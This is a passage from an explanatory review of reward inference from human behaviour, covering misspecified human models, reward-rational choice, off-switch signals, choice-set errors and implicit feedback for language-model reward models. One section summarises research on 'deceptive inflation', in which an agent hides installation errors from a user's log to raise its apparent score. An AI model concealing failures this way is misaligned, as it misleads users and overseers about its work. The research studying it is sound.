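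| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability the robot gave the true weight | Return from the inferred reward (best possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.86 |

The probabilities here are converted from the paper's log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. With four weights to choose from, guessing would give 25%. The returns come from a different inference method, whose search began at the true weights, so they probably overstate how well that method works. They also vary much less than the probabilities, because a robot can drive fairly well without inferring exactly what the driver wanted.

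These advantages depend on modelling the bias correctly. Suppose a nearby reward is worth 1 and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. Alice is too short-sighted to notice the distant reward, so she takes the nearby one either way. A robot that knows this learns nothing from her choice and still gives a 50% probability to the distant reward being worth 4. A robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 would lower that probability to 6%. If the distant reward is worth 4, the second robot would have done better not to watch her.

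In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one that kept its prior. In many cases, a robot did better than the one assuming Boltzmann rationality if it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the bias's strength or the mathematical form of short-sightedness wrong. This is a reason to model the main human biases at least roughly, though the experiments only tested simulated people.

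### How far a nearly right model can mislead

A rough human model is useful only if small errors in it lead to small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a pessimistic and a hopeful answer to whether this holds. It quantifies the error in the human model using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical.

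The pessimistic answer comes from a theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to steer. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, a person could exist who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The proof constructs this person after the actions are observed, by making her unusually likely to choose actions within a tiny range around each observed one. The ranges are so narrow that they barely affect her overall divergence from the model, but they contain every action the robot observed.

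The hopeful answer excludes such people by requiring strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must be a single dome that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Hong and colleagues then proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

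Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the modelled and actual action probabilities. The divergence is an average over the states the person visits. With $c = 0.5$ and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this bound.

The bound's usefulness depends on $c$. For a Boltzmann chooser with two options and β = 1, the dome's curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the better option. The curvature is 0.25 when the options are equally good, but only about 0.007 when their rewards differ by 5. If differences that large are possible, a divergence of 0.01 allows a squared error of about 3. The guarantee is therefore weak for people who rarely err, whose choices also reveal little about how strongly they feel. The condition fails in some ordinary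 situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

In their experiments, smaller errors in the human model did lead to smaller errors in the inferred reward. They first used three gridworlds, where they simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or were short-sighted. They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and had the robot infer where the pad was. The simulated players either misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

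For the last test, ten people played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players together and used it as the "true" human. They then gave the robot a series of models that ran from near-perfect play towards this imitation, and its estimate of the pad's position became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The robot had only one number to infer, and each model was a blend that already contained some of the right answer, which isn't available to someone improving a human model in practice.

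Two Oxford researchers, Skalse and Abate (2022), reached a gloomier view in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which works out exactly which errors each standard human model tolerates when the robot has unlimited data. A model of people as perfectly rational tolerates none. The Boltzmann model does much better. A wrong β only rescales the rewards, so the robot still ranks all courses of action correctly, although with little data it will be too confident or too cautious. The Boltzmann model also lets the robot identify the best course of action for anyone whose most likely action in every state is the best one. Short-sighted people don't meet that condition, and none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world.

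*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then showed that the resulting error can be very large even if the discount factor is only slightly wrong. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.99, the robot assumes it is 0.98, and we add 0.99 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to her reward at every step, where Φ can be any function of the state. With Alice's discount factor, these additions cancel out along any route, except for a constant that depends on where she starts, so her behaviour doesn't change. With the robot's, 0.01 × Φ(next state) is left over at every step. If Φ is 1,000 when a vase is broken and 0 otherwise, this adds a reward of 10 for every step that ends with a broken vase. The robot sees the same behaviour with or without the additions, so it cannot be right about both reward functions.

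This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who proved that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect. However, the two proofs allow different reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow every possible one, including those with enormous terms that cancel out, and a model fails to meet their guarantee if there is a single bad case. In Hong and colleagues' gridworld experiments, the only unknown was the value of the goal, between 1 and 4, so such terms could not occur. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis and that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, but only if the true reward function is among those that remain.

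They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. A reward function with tiny parameters is very close to its negative by that measure, though the two recommend opposite behaviour. The results suggest that better human models will usually help when the robot already knows roughly what kind of thing people want. When it doesn't, better models aren't guaranteed to help, and good predictions of behaviour could hide the robot's mistakes about what people want.

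### People who see only part of what happened

A human model can also be wrong about what the person knows. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Standard RLHF assumes that the people comparing outputs saw everything relevant.

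In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), including Russell and Dragan, studied what happens when people judge an AI's behaviour after seeing only part of it. In one example, an AI agent is meant to install software and the user sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a silent log may mean either that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. If she thinks the two explanations of a silent log are equally likely, she values it at −3, the average of −6 and 0. Hiding the error therefore raises the agent's apparent score from −5 to −3 while lowering its true score from −5 to −6.

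Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent spends effort proving that it did well, for instance by filling the log with unwanted detail. They proved that if what people see depends only on what happened, and RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, that behaviour must show one or both of these problems. The proof models people as Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs, so neither problem requires any bias beyond a limited view.

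The obvious remedy is to model what the user can see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, while standard RLHF failed in all four. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. The remaining case failed because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparing logs cannot show which the user prefers. Lang and colleagues proved that when the comparisons do contain enough information, a slightly wrong model of the user's beliefs causes only a small error. As with log-concavity, this guarantee depends on first ruling out the ambiguous cases.

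### Biased feedback in language models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found systematic errors in the reward models that RLHF produces. It tested whether these models favour answers that flatter the user, pad out the text or make vague claims. Overall, the models' rankings differed from the majority human preference in 39.4% of evaluations. The test pairs isolated the suspect features, so this is not an error rate for ordinary answers. Human bias can't fully explain these errors, because the models departed from what most people preferred. The paper traced the problem partly to training data in which these features were unevenly spread between the answers people chose and those they rejected.

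*One Bias After Another* (2026) found two further biases in reward models, which can favour an answer because of its position or because its style resembles that of a particular language model. The researchers reduced the biases they targeted by intervening inside the reward model. This method works only for biases that someone has already identified, a limitation Shah and colleagues had hoped to avoid by learning the planner.

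*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) stays closer to the Boltzmann formula. It estimates how rational a person was likely to be when making each comparison, and gives less weight to the doubtful ones. If one answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's, the formula gives a reliable judge (β = 1) an 88% chance of choosing it and an unreliable one (β = 0.1) only 55%, so an unreliable judge's choice has little effect on the reward model. This limits the damage from biased comparisons, but a low β still treats errors as random. If most judges favour longer answers, giving their choices less weight reduces the learned preference for length without reversing it.

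## From 2020: treating every human signal as a choice

By 2020, researchers had one method for learning preferences from the state of a room (RLSP), another for written reward functions (inverse reward design) and several for demonstrations. A robot living with Alice would get all of these signals from her and would need to weigh them against each other. Jeon and colleagues proposed a framework, reward-rational (implicit) choice, that models each signal as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody showed her the options. For example, when Alice switches the robot off, she could have left it running, and when she tells it to avoid the rug, she could have told it something else.

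### Options and what they stand for

To use the framework, a researcher specifies two things for each kind of signal. The choice set $C$ contains the options the person could have picked. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, because a reward function scores trajectories and has nothing to say about a sentence or a button press. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the person's choice $c^*$:

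$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory. The formula uses an average reward, $\mathbb{E}[r(\xi)]$, because some options stand for a whole range of trajectories.

The maximum-entropy justification for the Boltzmann formula builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Let ε be the average shortfall in Alice's choices. Maximising the entropy, $-\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$, while holding the average reward at ε below the best and making the probabilities sum to 1, gives a condition for every option:

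$$-\ln P(c) - 1 + \beta \, r(\psi(c)) + \lambda = 0$$

The multipliers β and λ enforce the two constraints. Solving for $P(c)$ gives a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))$, so β follows from ε and needs no separate assumption. With two options worth 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0. The link to Simon is a bit loose, since his chooser accepts any option above a threshold, while this derivation fixes only the average shortfall.

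Jeon and colleagues went through the existing kinds of feedback and wrote down both ingredients for each:

| Signal | Choice set | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Correction (a push) | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
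| Switching off | Press the switch, or do nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Language | Every instruction in the robot's repertoire | A random trajectory that fits the instruction |
| Proxy reward (written by a designer) | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |
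| Initial state | Every state the room could be in | A random past that ends in that state |

Some of these rows add to an old method. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but if Alice had wanted that, she could have said "stay still". A robot that considers what else she might have said won't conclude that she wants it to stay still. The grounding for punishment reflects experiments in which people praised and punished a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a punishment may mean only that the robot did worse than expected.

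The version in the last row can give different answers from RLSP, although Jeon and colleagues call the results almost the same. RLSP works out the probability of each possible past and adds up those that end in the observed room. The new version first averages the rewards of those pasts, inside the exponent, and then compares the observed room with other rooms Alice could have left. In the earlier example, three of four paths across the room would break the vase, and breaking it lowers Alice's reward by 3 if she minds. RLSP gives a probability of 0.78 that she minds, and the new version gives 0.66. If 99 paths in 100 broke the vase, RLSP's answer would rise to 0.94, but the new version's would still be 0.66. This is because averaging discards the number of ways the room could have ended up in each state, which is much of the reason an intact vase is informative.

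### What a press of the off switch reveals

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug when Alice switches it off. Stopping is worth 0 to her. Letting it continue is worth −2 if the rug matters and +1 if it doesn't, because the robot would finish its errand. At β = 1, she presses the switch with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$ if the rug matters and $1/(1+e^{1}) = 0.27$ if it doesn't. A robot that started with even odds should then believe that the rug matters with probability 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. At β = 5, the same press raises that probability to 0.99. Doing nothing is also a choice, so if Alice lets the robot cross at β = 1, the probability falls to 0.14.

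Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If Alice's true β is 5 and the robot assumes 1, it reaches the right conclusion too cautiously. If her true β is 1 and the robot assumes 5, it is 99% sure after every press that the rug matters, but it would be wrong 23% of the time.

The grounding can also go wrong. This robot stopped before it reached the rug, but if it had stopped in the middle of the rug, "staying put from then on" would mean a long stay there. If every moment there counts against the robot, it could take the press as evidence that Alice likes having it on the rug.

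Most earlier work had set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of signal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave the person a known reward function to pursue, collected her feedback, and found the β that made it most probable. In simulated gridworlds, four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback each were enough for the estimate to work about as well as the true β. When the simulated person was very noisy, the estimate worked much better than assuming β = 1. They also proved that when someone doesn't pick the best option, the probability of her choice under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, so they advise guessing low when there is no good estimate.

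Estimating β also helped when the simulated person was short-sighted or judged a trajectory mainly by its best moment. It didn't help with optimists, and a robot that knew the actual bias often did far better. In a study with seven people, the researchers added slippery controls to make demonstrations hard to give. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but mattered little for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It was particularly useful when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison.

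The calibration step is awkward because it needs cases where the robot already knows what the person wants, as did the better-performing of the two bias-learning algorithms that Shah and colleagues tested in 2019. A researcher can tell someone to avoid the red squares in a game, but it is harder to give her a preference about hallways and watch her act on it.

### Combining signals and asking for more

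If the signals are independent once the reward function is given, the robot can multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, C_i, \beta_i)$$

At β = 1, Alice's press was 3.3 times as likely if the rug matters as if it doesn't. Suppose she later pushes the robot away from the rug, and the push is three times as likely if the rug matters. The odds become 9.8 to 1, and the robot's belief that the rug matters rises from 0.77 to 0.91.

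Jeon and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer's reward function worked in two training scenes, but many other reward functions fitted the same behaviour. Some sent the arm too close to the person in new scenes. One improved trajectory and one comparison then ruled out every reward function that produced bad behaviour in any of the four scenes. Because the answers were error-free, the demonstration shows how signals complement each other but not how well the method handles mistakes.

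The same formula lets the robot calculate how much it expects each kind of feedback to reduce its uncertainty, and request the most informative kind. In simulated tests on coloured grids, again with error-free answers, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern: demonstrations left the fewest reward functions consistent with the feedback after five queries, but comparisons left the fewest when queries were unlimited. They explain that a demonstration rules out a lot at once, because it shows that one trajectory is better than all the alternatives from the same start. But it never ranks those alternatives against each other, while comparisons can rank any two trajectories.

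This order can reverse when people are unreliable. Ghosal and colleagues found that a very noisy person's comparisons were more informative than her demonstrations, even if her β was the same for both. Someone who chooses almost at random from thousands of trajectories will usually pick one that reveals little, while a robot can select two trajectories whose comparison is sure to be relevant.

### The choice of signal is evidence too

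Multiplying probabilities treats each signal as if it were the only kind Alice could have given, but she may have had several ways to intervene. If she switched the robot off when she could have pushed it around the rug and let it finish its errand, the rug was probably not her only objection. Jeon and colleagues call choosing between kinds of feedback "meta-choice". They model it with a second Boltzmann formula, in which she first picks a kind of feedback according to the reward it is likely to lead to, then picks an option within it. Another parameter, β₀, measures how reliably she makes the first pick.

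They tested the idea in a gridworld where a robot heads for a goal near lava, and a simulated person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction passes through lava, so switching the robot off is the best response. A robot that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava is bad. In another layout, a correction is best, and the same robot inferred from the person's choice not to switch it off that reaching the goal was important. In both layouts, this robot had lower regret than one that looked only at the signal it received, and the gap widened as β₀ increased.

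The simulated person followed the same two-stage formula that the robot assumed, which favours the method. When the researchers gave the robot a wrong β₀, moderate errors did little harm as long as the person was weighing up the kinds of feedback. When she picked between them at random, a robot that treated her choice as informative did markedly worse. This failure is realistic, because people may well use whichever kind of feedback is easiest to give.

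Meta-choice therefore undermines the independence assumption behind the product formula. Jeon and colleagues say the assumption is reasonable when the robot decides which kind of feedback to request, since the person then has no such choice to make. It fails when she can choose the kind of feedback herself, as she usually can outside a laboratory. Traces such as a tidy hallway are an exception, because she didn't select them to communicate.

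### Guessing the options wrongly

For most signals other than comparisons, the robot has to guess the choice set. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) examined how much harm a wrong guess can do. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. Because she never saw the other pack, her purchase is no evidence of which one she would prefer. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

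They sorted such errors by whether the person had the best option available and by how the robot's assumed choice set relates to her actual one. They then simulated demonstrations in gridworlds with lava, with 24 cases per class, and measured regret against a robot given the true choice set. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Did she have the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
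|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The bottom row shows the dangerous case. Suppose Alice can demonstrate only two routes, both long and through lava, and she picks the slightly better one. If the robot leaves out her other route and wrongly assumes she could have taken several short, safe ones, her choice looks like the worst available. The robot then infers that she enjoys long trips through lava, when in fact she dislikes them. If it adds the imaginary routes but keeps her other real one, it can at least infer that she avoided something worse.

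The median regret was 0 in every class, but the worst case in the bottom row reached 24.7, so a few very bad cases account for most of the 2.059 average. Small errors can also matter. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, while the robot's set included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The resulting regret was 0.67.

The first two rows of the table mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. Suppose the person would choose the same option from either set, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. Swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. A real robot's errors aren't guaranteed to be balanced in this way.

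Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt, because this makes the bottom row less likely. However, they drew the choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) give the opposite advice. In their example, a person uses a joystick to try to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the controls are so difficult that the best she can do is spill three quarters of it. A robot that thinks she could have made any movement concludes that she wants coffee spilled. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, if a person always picks her best option, at worst the robot learns the wrong reward function when it assumes too many options and learns nothing when it assumes too few.

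Their robot compares a demonstration only with noisier or simpler versions of it, which the person could presumably have produced. Ten students taught a real robot arm three tasks that were designed so that they could not demonstrate them properly, which favored this method. The method recovered the intended reward more accurately than assuming that the students could give any demonstration, and the students preferred its results.

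Jonnavittula and Losey proved that too large a set of options makes a robot overconfident, while in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to make the robot underconfident. The proof assumes that the human chooses without error, so an extra option can only rule out reward functions. Under the Boltzmann formula with a finite β, an extra option can also make the remaining reward functions harder to tell apart.

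The advice conflicts less than it appears to. In the peanut, lava and coffee examples, the harm comes from assuming the person had better options when she didn't. A small set of options is safer if she is clumsy, rushed or badly informed, while a large one makes more sense if she is capable and the robot might otherwise overlook what she turned down. Either way, the robot needs information about her abilities and attention that her choice doesn't reveal. This difficulty remains with language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the assumption of complete information about the available choices as a limitation of learning from demonstrations.

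### Use in 2026

Large choice sets also make the formula hard to compute. The sum in its denominator runs over every option, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that for demonstrations this set may be infinite. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) say the framework unifies the kinds of feedback but doesn't by itself provide a scalable method. They train one neural network to estimate a range of plausible rewards, and score the estimates against demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. On standard simulated benchmarks, learning from several kinds of feedback jointly beat learning from one. They also changed the model of stopping so that the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate, rather than making a single decision between stopping and carrying on. This makes the timing of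 a stop informative too.

In a paper that appeared in July, Larian and colleagues build directly on the framework to study a teacher who already knows the reward function and looks for the smallest set of environments and feedback that will convey it. They assume a very high β, so each piece of feedback becomes an inequality requiring the preferred trajectory to score at least as well as the other. The teacher first picks environments that make different inequalities available, then picks feedback within them. Several environments are necessary because feedback in a room without lava cannot show how bad lava is.

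They tried this on two families of 50 small gridworlds, holding back ten from each for testing. Robots taught this way had zero or nearly zero regret in the unseen gridworlds, while robots given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. The result assumes an ideal teacher who knows the reward function exactly and never errs, which avoids the problems of estimating β and guessing choice sets.

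Companies that run language models have a more practical reason to care about leaked signals. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever click thumbs up or thumbs down. Many more copy an answer, share it or move on. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (March 2026) trained reward models on this kind of behaviour. Such training can't simply treat an uncopied answer as a bad one, because a satisfied user may have had no reason to copy it.

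Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each answer: that the user liked it, and that she would act on her opinion. Suppose half of all answers are good and users copy only good ones. If they copy 80% of the good answers to factual questions, an uncopied answer still has a 17% chance of being good. If they copy only 5% of the good answers in casual conversation, the chance is 49%, so not copying is almost no evidence of dislike. On a dataset of safety judgements, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated not copying as dislike. But the researchers simulated the copying from datasets that already had explicit labels. How readily the simulated users acted depended on whether they liked the answer and not on the kind of question, so the test didn't reproduce the difference between factual questions and conversation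 that motivates the method.

Wang and colleagues arrived at the same problem from research on recommender systems, and they neither cite nor use reward-rational choice. In that framework's terms, not copying is an option, just as leaving the robot running was an option for Alice. Not copying counts as evidence only if copying was in the user's choice set. A user who never thought of copying is like the shopper who never saw the cheaper peanuts.

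Chang and colleagues learned from real people what their behaviour meant, so they did not have to guess the choice set. Fifty-nine paid workers asked language models 1,336 questions and rated the answers while the researchers recorded their mouse movements and, through webcams, their gaze. Reward models given only the text picked the preferred of two answers about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The mouse data was more useful than the gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through long answers to read them. The method still needs explicit ratings to learn what the movements mean, and the workers knew that the researchers were recording them.
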